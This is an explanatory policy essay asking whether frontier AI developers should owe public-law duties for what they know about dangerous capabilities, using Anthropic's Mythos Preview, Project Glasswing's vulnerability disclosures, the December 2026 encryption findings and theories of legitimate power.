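# Should private AI developers owe public-law duties for what they know about dangerous capabilities?

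## The question and the legal terms it rests on

Frontier developers are the few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. When they test their models, they learn things that outsiders do not know, some of them dangerous. For example, a developer might learn that its model can break into a bank's servers, or that the model has already found a vulnerability that makes this possible. Capability knowledge is what a developer knows about anything its models can do, or have discovered, that someone could use to cause serious harm. Developers leave much of this knowledge unpublished.

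Intelligence agencies have held knowledge about dangerous capabilities for decades, under statutes and the oversight of inspectors and legislative committees, while companies hold it under company law and answer mainly to their boards and shareholders. Should a private developer also owe the public the same sort of duties that a public body owes when it decides what to do with such knowledge?

A company that finds its unreleased model can discover serious flaws in widely used software must decide whom to tell, who gets access to the model, and when. This decision raises most of the issues in dispute. Anthropic faced it in the spring of 2026 with a model named Claude Mythos Preview, and its documents show in unusual detail how a company handles it.

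The flaws that matter most are zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) adds that no patch exists for them. The timing of a warning therefore matters. Warning the software's maker lets work on a fix begin, but warning the wrong person, or everyone at once, gives attackers a way in before the fix is ready.

### The decision inside a company

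Directors of an American company owe fiduciary duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders. They must inform themselves before they decide and must not put their private interests first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of those its conduct affects. Even so, a hospital that runs flawed software has no seat on the board and no right to be heard by it.

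Company law does not require the board to consult anyone outside the company, and much of the work happens well below board level. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview (the technical report that accompanies the model) describes how the company assesses risk. Staff experts write up what the model can do, colleagues comment, and a company official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final decision on how the model changes the company's published account of risk. Anthropic also gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, to examine. It then chose to release the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive work. The framework that governs these assessments is voluntary, and Anthropic notes that even this framework did not require it to withhold the model from general sale.

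AI developers have separate rules of their own for telling software makers about flaws. Security researchers have long practised coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows 90 days for flaws that the company reports before 1 January 2027. For flaws reported from that date, it allows 30 days for the more severe ones and 45 for the rest. A maintainer (whoever looks after the software) can dispute the severity rating, on which Anthropic generally undertakes to defer, or ask for another two weeks. Anthropic also keeps the right to change the deadlines in extenuating circumstances. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets out that company's rules for flaws it finds in other people's software.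 The federal government has announced a coordination programme called Gold Eagle, but experts who spoke to Geller (2026) for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought its promises were overblown.

Anthropic grants access to the model through contracts, which at first required partners to keep their findings inside the programme. In May 2026 it loosened the terms to let partners share findings with regulators, industry groups, maintainers and the public (Quartz, 2026). Until then, a private agreement limited what a partner could pass to a regulator. Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, describes Anthropic as "behaving like a regulator" because it sets the terms of disclosure, access and deployment.

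A board keeps minutes, which shareholders can inspect if they show a proper purpose. Apart from what particular reporting laws require, any further record is largely the company's choice. Anthropic has chosen to publish a fair amount. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers by 2 November and acknowledged other confirmed flaws that it had not yet reported for lack of capacity. It also posts a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, so that outsiders can check the details against it once the company publishes them. However, the dates beside the fingerprints come from the company's own records. Nearly three weeks after the dashboard opened, the security firm VulnCheck complained that ten findings were past the company's 90-day deadline and still undisclosed. The complaint appeared on the vendor's blog and was not an audit. Anthropic may have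 had good reasons for the delay, but VulnCheck had no right to demand them.

A director who objects can vote no. Shareholders can eventually replace the board, and they can sue, though American courts rarely second-guess a decision that informed directors took in good faith. The people whom the flaw endangers can do none of these things. The American government can overrule a developer, but it did so with a tool that lawmakers built for another purpose. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) reports that the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. The shutdown makes the argument in Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* (April 2026), that no government could have stopped Anthropic had it chosen a wide release, look too strong. Yet the executive order of June 2026 on frontier models set up only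 voluntary review, without authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

### The same decision inside an agency

CEPA notes that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for electronic intelligence, is reportedly already using the same model, Mythos. If so, the agency has to decide what to do about each flaw and, separately, who may use the model.

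An equities process is a government procedure for deciding whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it for intelligence use. *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favors disclosure unless the government can demonstrate an overriding interest in using the flaw. An agency that knows of a flaw submits a description of it, a list of the affected products and a recommendation. A secretariat run by the NSA must then notify the other participating agencies, including some with no interest in exploiting the flaw, such as the Departments of Commerce and the Treasury.

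An agency with a stake in the outcome can object. If the officials cannot agree, an interagency board votes, and an agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council, which answers to the president. A decision to keep a flaw secret is reviewed each year. The secretariat also writes an annual report, at least a summary of which is public.

Access to the model would fall under the rules on classified information. An official with legal authority to classify sets the level of secrecy, and users need a clearance and a work-related reason for access. A cleared official who thinks the secrecy is improper can formally challenge it. The agency's director answers to the secretary of defence and the president, and an inspector general can examine the files. The intelligence committees of Congress can ask the agency to explain its actions and can cut its budget.

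The agency is subject to three checks that the company is not. Officials who speak for other interests must hear of the flaw and can force a vote on it, people outside the agency can demand the record, and those who can overrule the agency hold elected office or answer to someone who does. These checks fall short of a public hearing, and neither the maker of the flawed software nor the hospital gets a vote. The equities process rests on executive policy, which a president can rewrite, and the agency that most wants to keep flaws secret also maintains the records. The process may also be unable to handle the volume. Healey and Daniel argue that it must change to deal with the coming surge of AI-found flaws, and a procedure that takes one flaw at a time would struggle with the 37,966 candidate findings that Anthropic listed in November.

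### What public bodies owe

These features come from the wider set of public-law duties, which are obligations typical of public bodies: to act within granted powers, give reasons, follow fair procedure, disclose, and submit to outside review. The middle column gives everyday examples, and the right-hand column applies each duty to a developer that knows of flaws it has not published.

| Duty | Plain example | What it would mean for a developer |
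|---|---|---|
| Act within granted powers | A health inspector may close a restaurant because of rats, but not because of the owner's politics. | It could hold back a flaw only on grounds that a statute lists. |
| Give reasons | A council that refuses a house extension tells the owner why. | It would explain to a hospital why the hospital got no access to the model. |
| Follow fair procedure | A medical board hears a doctor before it takes away her licence. | It would hear the software's maker before it set a publication date. |
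| Disclose | A police force releases records when a citizen files a valid request. | It would report how many flaws it was holding, and for how long. |
| Submit to outside review | A taxpayer takes a disputed bill to court. | A judge or an inspector could reopen its decision. |

Public-law duties govern how a body makes decisions but leave it considerable freedom over the outcome. Their strength also varies between public bodies. An intelligence agency discloses mostly to cleared overseers, while a city library has far less information to keep secret.

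Anthropic's disclosure policy already resembles parts of the table. Anthropic listens to maintainers' views on severity and promises to give a reason when extenuating circumstances lead it to adjust a deadline. But the company can change this policy on its own, which it could not do with a public-law duty. It cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 or 45, perhaps wisely, and could lengthen it again next year without asking anyone. American constitutional law offers little help here, because under the state action doctrine constitutional limits bind the government and apply to private parties only in narrow exceptions.

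### Legitimacy, and three claims that people run together

Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind or endanger others, which is different from making them well. *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, an essay by a Harvard law student, Gantt (2026), shows the difference in a separate dispute, in which Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Gantt agrees with both refusals but objects that an unelected board made a choice for the whole country, and that the public cannot hold that board to account or stop a later one from reversing the choice.

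The argument changes when applied to software flaws. The Defense Department knew the terms and could look for another supplier, but people who depend on flawed software usually do not know that anyone has made a decision about them. That arguably makes the complaint stronger, but it also makes the remedy harder, since nobody can consult the public about a flaw without revealing it.

Writers who start from this complaint arrive at quite different remedies, often under the same words. At least three separate claims are in play.

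The most modest claim is that developers should be subject to regulation. A legislature or an agency sets limits and punishes breaches, and the company makes decisions for its own reasons within those limits. Chemical plants are heavily regulated, for example, but nobody expects their owners to hold hearings or publish their reasoning.

Another claim is that developers should owe duties typical of public bodies. The company would still decide whom to tell about the flaw, but it would have to decide in the way the table sets out. Private firms sometimes have such duties already. For example, an American electricity company must generally notify a household and let it dispute the bill before cutting off the supply. Gantt's title can mislead on this point because he uses "public law" to mean rules that elected representatives make. He wants those representatives to write the limits, which does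 not by itself require a company to behave like a public body.

The third claim is that the state should make the decisions itself. An agency would choose who gets the model and when the software's maker hears of the flaw, and the company would comply. This can be hard to distinguish from regulation. Just Security proposes that regulators test a model before wide release and pause it if its capabilities cross thresholds defined in advance. That is regulation if the thresholds are precise, but if they are vague, the regulator in effect decides each release.

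State control need not bring public-law duties with it. De Mooy accepts that the government may reasonably review powerful models before release, but asks whether the review works as a governance process, with published thresholds, fixed timelines and accountability, or merely leaves decisions to officials' discretion. She found the American arrangement of mid-2026 much closer to discretion, because the White House said it would keep its review framework secret. Gantt recounts that after the June shutdown, Anthropic itself called for "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company was asking the state to owe it very nearly the same public-law duties that its critics want it to owe everyone else.

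### The main positions

- Advocates of public authority hold that decisions which expose strangers to grave danger belong to people whom the public can remove, however wisely a company might choose.
- Advocates of regulation would leave developers to run their own affairs inside legal limits, with a regulator able to pause a release.
- A middle position lets the company keep the decision but makes it give reasons, keep records and accept outside review.
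- Those who look to company law reply that directors may already weigh public safety, above all in a public benefit corporation, while Gantt expects fiduciary duty to disfavour costly restraint once a company has public shareholders.
- Supporters of private governance, which is rule-making, certification or enforcement by non-state bodies, put their trust in arrangements such as the audits and third-party evaluations that six companies voluntarily accepted in September 2026, and that the president called "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).
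- The Trump administration has preferred voluntary sharing of models, and its June order warned against "overly burdensome regulation", as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported.
- Critics of state power answer that a government which keeps flaws for its own attacks, and can shut down a model without published criteria, is no safer a holder of this knowledge than a company.
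- Advocates of public charters or public ownership think that duties added from outside will give way under commercial pressure, and would change what the developer is or who owns it.

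## What developers know compared with intelligence agencies

A developer may have three kinds of dangerous knowledge, which lose their value at different rates. It may have a list of specific secrets, such as unpatched flaws, each of which loses most of its value once users install a fix. It may have a method, in the form of a model that can keep finding flaws after the current list runs out. It may also have test results on unreleased models, from which it learns what anyone with a similar model will be able to do later.

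A thief who stole a developer's list of security flaws could exploit them only until they were fixed, but one who stole the model could use it to find more. Test results are of little direct use to a thief, but they would be very useful to a bank or ministry deciding how soon to replace its systems.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, could find zero-day vulnerabilities and write exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in) without human help. Chosen partners received it through Project Glasswing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft among the first partners. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice* reports that the Pentagon also took part, despite its dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and weapons.

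Anthropic decided who joined Glasswing. The programme had about 50 partners by late May, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that it later added roughly 150 organisations in over 15 countries. In October Anthropic made Glasswing part of a wider scheme with three tiers of access. Glasswing members move into the least restricted tier, which is for organisations that test systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that Anthropic and the American government together vet each member of that tier. Public officials therefore now have some part in admissions, apparently by agreement with the company rather than under a licensing law.

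Anthropic's partners had asked for the confidentiality terms that it loosened in May, a company spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal, according to Tech Brew's summary of the report. A bank, for example, may well not want its rivals to learn how many security holes it has. But Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, objected in a letter at about the same time that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others".

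Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. It said the work was now delayed by checking the flaws, telling the people responsible and writing fixes, rather than by finding them.

Later counts support this. The latest full count of findings from Anthropic's own searches of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, runs to 2 November 2026. It covers every Claude model, not only Mythos Preview. Of the 5,087 findings Anthropic had reported by then, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629, or about one in eight. The findings concerned 680 projects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). In May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596, or about one in sixteen, according to the Cloud Security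 Alliance. The proportion patched has since doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch has grown from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

The number of flaws that maintainers have not yet heard about is harder to measure. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of Anthropic's candidate findings and confirmed 6,009, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the checked findings to maintainers. It therefore seems to have held roughly 4,100 confirmed flaws that it had not yet reported, though some may be duplicates. Anthropic sent its other 3,225 reports to maintainers without the outside check and warns that they may include false positives.

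Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, doubts that the findings are worth as much as their number implies. His *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) counts only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's figure is 629, though the ledger may simply be out of date. But the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. VulnCheck also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had used. The low count of attacks could mean either that the flaws were minor or that the warnings arrived in time.

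Anthropic's partners have found far more flaws than Anthropic has. They reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* traces that total to 33 organisations. Of these and the roughly 5,500 flaws from Anthropic's own scanning, more than 33,000 were of high or critical severity, and some 9,300 patches were out by October. Extrapolating from a survey of its partners, Anthropic believes the true total is at least five times higher. Much of the detailed knowledge probably stays with the partners. A company that finds a flaw in its own product can fix it without telling Anthropic where it was, so Anthropic may hold little more than the totals.

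### The encryption findings of December 2026

A weakness in encryption can be much more serious than a flaw in one program, because many thousands of products may rely on the same mathematics. Two separate discoveries in this field became public within a week, and early reports described them as one.

Anthropic announced one of them itself, on 30 November. Its unreleased models had found a new theoretical way to attack the mathematics behind two standards for post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption and digital signature methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic said the result broke nothing in practice. Independent cryptographers noted that the method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical (Sabin, 2026, *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings*). Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan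 went further and said Anthropic had found no improved attack on the adopted standards (Free Press Journal, *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*). Outsiders could reach these judgements within days because Anthropic had published the work.

The other discovery is unpublished and concerns encryption now in use. On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had told the government of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". It said that these discoveries and quantum computing together posed a significant threat, and urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum methods immediately. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the warning to Anthropic's published result, but an American official told the Wall Street Journal that it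 concerned a different discovery. The Journal's report also appeared in the Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

On the same day, the NSA issued a calmer statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, and the Office of the National Cyber Director. They wrote that they had consulted the companies and judged that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question. Steve Povolny of the security firm Exabeam argued in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* that the two announcements concern different questions, although they look contradictory. Nobody can read most encrypted traffic today, but adversaries are already collecting it, hoping to read it later, so a secret that must last twenty years may be at risk now even if a bank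 payment is not.

On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models in recent months, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the companies, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but they do not affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's published papers. The companies said they told the American government promptly and have since consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

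Neither the companies nor the agencies have named the affected algorithms or said how much computing power an attack would need. The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and have not said whether they found the same weakness. Since the post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics, the problem is presumably in the older methods they will replace, but those are a broad category.

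Citing unnamed sources, VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic claimed far less in their own statement. VandeHei adds that the administration asked the companies to pause this research, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Cornelißen (2026), in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*, relays a New York Times report that the request would have left further work to a small, separate team in close contact with the NSA. OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention a pause in their statement, but they endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

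The one partial check on this from outside the United States comes from Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. He told the Financial Times that the discovery was "new" and "valid", according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. He too said there was no immediate danger. Officials of two governments therefore take the finding seriously, but no independent cryptographer has been able to examine it in public, whereas several publicly examined Anthropic's post-quantum result.

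### What agencies hold that companies do not

Suppose a developer and the NSA know of the same weakness in the encryption of a foreign ministry's messages. The developer could probably do very little with it, having no copy of the messages and no lawful way to get one.

The agency may have been intercepting those messages for years. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, intelligence agencies in the United States and elsewhere store huge quantities of data that they cannot yet read. A new weakness might let them read some of it at once. Agencies can also use human sources. A recruited official can reveal which server matters or when the ministry changes its equipment, and may be able to install something on a machine that no outsider can reach.

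The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American statute against hacking, also treats developers and intelligence agencies differently. A company that used a flaw to enter a stranger's network would commit a crime under the Act, but the lawfully authorised work of American intelligence agencies is exempt. An agency can therefore use a flaw that a company would treat as a liability to report and fix.

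Agencies also have secrets, and outsiders cannot tell how many. VandeHei notes that tens of thousands of people work at the NSA's headquarters, where some of the best tools have long been highly classified. The agency has been using AI for months to test cryptographic standards and has kept the results secret, according to a New York Times report cited by Cornelißen. Outsiders cannot compare Anthropic's public count of flaws, whatever its quality, with the NSA's because the NSA has not published one.

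Nobody can show that AI developers rival intelligence agencies in general. Developers have no comparable access to targets, no spies and no authority to use what they find. If they rival agencies at anything, it is at finding weaknesses that others have missed.

Even there the evidence is incomplete. The NSA's haste in December may mean that the companies found something it did not know. But an agency that had known of the weakness for years would also have had good reason to issue a warning once it learned that private companies, and therefore perhaps China, could find it too. Whitehouse's word "new" is probably the best public evidence that the companies found the weakness before the agencies did. His centre is part of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, which is well placed to judge. But an official whose colleagues already knew of the weakness would be unlikely to say so.

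The NSA's reported use of Mythos is better evidence. It suggests that developers are ahead in building such tools, since an agency with an equally good tool of its own would have less reason to borrow one from a company, though it might still want to learn what other users of the model could do. But the agency can now use Mythos itself, and it may also see some of the developers' test results. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, people outside the companies and the government know the least about unreleased models.

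Developers can give the public a dangerous method or withhold it, a power that intelligence agencies ordinarily lack. In December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they were strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to attack cryptography. In doing so, they were deciding what their customers anywhere could do. This power may be a stronger reason to treat developers like public bodies than any secrets they hold.

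### How long a developer's lead lasts

A developer gains less power from knowledge that a competitor will find next month than an intelligence agency gains from a secret it keeps for ten years. How long the developer is the only one to have the knowledge depends on whether it concerns a flaw, a model or a test result.

A developer that finds a software flaw appears to have a short and shrinking lead over others who could find it. Anthropic gave this as one reason for cutting its disclosure deadlines. Older practice assumed that two people were unlikely to find the same flaw independently, but Anthropic says a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. The company is describing its own field and has published no rate of rediscovery. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Google's Project Zero,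 a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, will also cut its deadline, from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. On the day Anthropic announced its change, Google's threat analysts also reported finding a server with software that an attacker had built to research flaws and turn them into weapons.

The encryption findings support the same conclusion, but less firmly. Two competing companies found weaknesses in internet cryptography within the same few months. If they found the same weakness, neither was far ahead of the other. If they found different ones, their results provide little evidence about how fast a rival can catch up, though they suggest such discoveries are no longer rare.

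The length of a lead in models is harder to judge, partly because experts dispute whether Anthropic had much of one. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Schneier rejects the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He attributes much of that belief to good publicity and uncritical reporting, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details others would need to check its claims. His post is a short commentary and doesn't test the models. A convincing comparison would give several models the same unexamined code, without hints about where to look, and count the real flaws and false alarms each one reported. It is useful if a smaller model can recognise a flaw when shown the right page of code, but that doesn't show it could search the whole program.

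By the time Anthropic relaxed its confidentiality terms, its rivals OpenAI and the French company Mistral were already pitching comparable models to large organisations, including European banks, Tech Brew reported. In June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned of a coming change in both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They expected advanced hacking capabilities to become broadly available within the year, even though companies were restricting access, according to CyberScoop, which also notes that they cited no classified evidence for this. The agencies may still have had good grounds for their forecast, which runs until June 2027.

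Openly available models normally trail the best private ones, and that delay roughly limits how long withholding a model can protect anyone. Competitors can shorten the delay through distillation, which means training their own models on another model's answers. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation requires access to the original model's answers, so a company that restricts access to a model also makes it harder to distill.

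A thief could take a model that the company has never released. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Financial Times placed OpenAI and Anthropic at about the third of five levels on a security scale from the research organisation RAND, or slightly below it, meaning that they could withstand ordinary attackers but not espionage by a foreign state. This weakens the comparison with an intelligence agency, because a developer might discover as much as an agency but be much worse at protecting what it finds. The companies wrote on 5 December that they had tightened security around their most capable models and restricted access to the encryption findings, but outsiders cannot yet judge how well these measures work.

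Test results on unreleased models go out of date as soon as others build something similar, but the developer gets new ones each time it trains a better model. It may therefore keep knowing more than the public even if no single result stays exclusive for long. Anthropic had not released the models behind its November paper, and both companies found the encryption weaknesses while testing models that their customers had never used.

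All these estimates measure a lead over people who are looking for the same flaws. Hospitals and volunteer maintainers are not racing to discover flaws, and they remain in danger until someone writes a fix and they install it. Replacing encryption takes far longer than patching a single program. OpenAI and Anthropic, which know what the weaknesses are, plan to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027. Google has set a target of 2029, and federal agencies have until 2030, a deadline that an executive order brought forward from 2035. No upgrade will protect messages that someone has already copied and stored. The organisations that must plan this work do not know which algorithms are weak or by how much, and they depend on a few companies and agencies to tell them how urgent it is.

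## The argument that such decisions need public authority

A hospital planning to replace its encryption depends on what a few companies choose to reveal, and critics object to this dependence even when the companies choose well. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A developer that decides whom to tell about a dangerous capability, and who may use it, puts people who never agreed to the decision at grave risk.
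2. Such power is legitimate only if a body entitled to grant it has done so, rules bind its use, the people at risk can challenge it, and whoever holds it must answer to them or their representatives.
3. A company's board meets none of these conditions.
4. So either a public body must make the decision, or the company must owe public-law duties when it decides.

This version combines the claims of several writers, who stress different steps and want different remedies.

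### How its advocates put it

People were relieved when Anthropic held Mythos back, but Just Security argues that they should already have been protected, and that democracies should not have to "depend on the moral restraint of corporate leaders". The next company to build such a model may prefer to release it quickly and widely.

Gantt adds that private restraint can hinder public protection. When a company quietly sets a sensible limit, nobody protests and no legislator holds a hearing. He contrasts this with the 1970s, when a Senate inquiry exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI, and public anger led Congress to pass a surveillance law in 1978. By this reasoning, Anthropic's care with Mythos could delay a law that would bind less careful competitors.

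So far the opposite seems to have happened. Anthropic publicised its restraint, and *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman 2026) reports that worries about cybersecurity then prompted the Trump administration to set up its pre-release review of models. But Gantt would be unlikely to count that review as public law, because it is voluntary and largely secret.

Gantt would object even if a developer adopted exactly the disclosure deadlines that a good legislature would have chosen, because his concern is "who makes the rules", in the words of *Digital Technology's Democratic Deficits* (Blog of the APA, 2020).

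In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) treats power as legitimate when the people subject to it widely believe that its holder exercises it rightfully. Abiri's main evidence comes from social media, which gave people new ways to speak and organise but left them asking why a handful of firms should set the rules. Meta, which owns Facebook, created an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about posts and publishes reasons. Abiri thinks such a body can justify how a company decides, but not why the company should have the power to decide. By the same reasoning, Anthropic could copy every public-law duty into its own disclosure policy and still lack authority, because it would have written the rules itself.

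Abiri wants legislatures, regulators or other bodies that people already recognise to write the rules, explain them in plain language and review disputed decisions impartially. This could help because nobody can consult the public about a flaw without revealing it. A legislature could decide in advance how long developers may keep a flaw secret and whom they must tell first, and a reviewer sworn to secrecy could then check individual cases.

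But people can believe that power is rightful when it is not. Abiri cites research in China which found that legal forms, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made people more likely to see online censorship as legitimate. A government could presumably win the same acceptance for an arbitrary system of handling flaws. Abiri's account is therefore more useful for predicting when people will resist a developer's power than for judging whether their resistance is justified.

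Chesterman (2025) is more concerned with how much power has moved to private companies. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, he argues that the most important divide over AI may be between public and private, rather than between East and West or North and South. The research behind systems like ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities, but by 2022 industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University tracked. He compares today's technology companies to the East India Company, which by his account controlled half of world trade in the early nineteenth century and had its own army, though he grants that today's companies may lack such economic or military power. In his 2026 essay, he stresses that states can still regulate markets, restrict the supply of chips and impose costs on firms. But private firms decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards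 and when to release it.

A transfer of power to private hands can be legitimate, as when Britain privatised its telephone network by Act of Parliament. Chesterman's history supports the argument because no legislature decided that private firms should hold this kind of knowledge.

### What makes power over strangers legitimate

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives perhaps the best-known argument that good behaviour is not enough. In *Republicanism* (1997) he defines domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in another person's choices, whether or not anyone uses it. A slave with a kind master may suffer little interference but is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. For Pettit, power stops being arbitrary when the people under it can contest its use and force its holder to take account of their interests. Anthropic's restraint, however sincere, would not meet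 this test, because Anthropic could abandon it.

It is less clear that a developer dominates a hospital in Pettit's sense. The developer did not write the flawed software and will not attack it. If it finds a flaw and says nothing, the hospital is no worse off than if nobody had looked. But Pettit counts some failures to act as interference, such as a pharmacist refusing without good reason to sell an urgently needed medicine. A developer that says nothing about a confirmed flaw is a little like that pharmacist, but a developer that is still checking the flaw or waiting for the maintainer to write a patch has a good reason for its silence.

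The claim that developers put strangers at risk is stronger when it concerns models. By building Mythos, Anthropic created a new danger, because thieves could steal the model and customers could misuse it. Some executives openly accept such risks on other people's behalf. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". He may be right that the benefits are worth it, but the people who would be harmed have not agreed to accept that risk.

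In *Private Government* (2017), a book about employers, Elizabeth Anderson argues that government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying, and that it is private when those who must obey have no say in it and no standing to demand that anyone consider their interests. A hospital has no standing with an AI developer, but it doesn't take orders from one, so the comparison is only partial. Anderson's remarks on exit are more useful. She rejects the common defense of employers that workers can always quit, pointing out that Mussolini was still a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. If the freedom to leave does not make power legitimate, a developer can hardly defend itself by saying that its customers may go elsewhere, especially when the people at risk may not be customers.

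In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane discuss bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make global rules without a global electorate. They ask whether democratic states still consent to the institution, whether it respects basic human rights and keeps to its own procedures and goals, and whether outsiders have enough information to criticise it. They also ask whether a feasible alternative would bring greater benefits.

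This last test is missing from the numbered argument, in which results are irrelevant. Anyone who accepts the test must also compare the company with the public body that would replace it. If the company's board handles flaws well and the only available agency would handle them badly, then by this test the board has a better claim to decide than the argument allows, though it would still lack the consent of democratic states.

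These philosophers would not require an election every time a company finds a flaw. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), a study of automated decisions about matters such as jobs and welfare, Stone and Mittelstadt argue that private power needs justifying for many of the same reasons as state power, but that the right method depends on the kind of power and on the drawbacks of each method. Secret review by an inspector who answers to a legislature might therefore be enough for a software flaw, because a public hearing would help attackers.

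### Whether a board really meets none of the conditions

A board meets none of the conditions securely, and hardly any of them for the people most at risk, but the claim that it meets none at all is a little too strong. The law lets companies do research, and Anthropic has a published disclosure policy that allows some challenge. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* uses the word "contestability" for systems that permit public challenges and respond to them. Anthropic permits and responds to challenges when maintainers dispute its severity ratings, but the hospitals that run the software have no such right, and the company can rewrite the policy.

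Defenders of the companies can also argue that democracy has already authorised them, because Congress could regulate frontier models and has chosen not to, and in a free country people may generally do what no law forbids. But Just Security attributes the failure of several bills to partisanship, fights over whether federal law should override state law, and fear of losing to China, which suggests that Congress has been unable to agree rather than that it chose to leave the companies alone. Austin cites polls in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. These figures make it hard to argue that Congress's inaction reflects what the public wants. They do not show that the public wants companies to owe public-law duties, since neither question, as she reports it, was about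 such duties.

Austin also thinks officials are as unaccountable as executives, because both make these decisions in private meetings. If she is right, giving a decision to the government would not be enough to meet the conditions. The agency that received it would also have to follow published rules and answer to someone.

### Whether the argument proves too much

Many businesses endanger people who never agreed to the risk. A reckless bank can ruin people who never had an account there, an ineffective antibiotic can let an infection spread, and a car can kill a pedestrian. Yet almost nobody thinks that carmakers need public authority to choose their brakes. If the argument implies that carmakers do, it must be wrong.

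Its advocates can reply that these industries already answer to public authority. American regulators examine banks and approve new drugs before sale, and carmakers must report a safety defect to the federal regulator within five working days of identifying it. Just Security compares its proposal for a power to pause a model's release to stress tests, in which regulators check whether a bank could survive a crisis.

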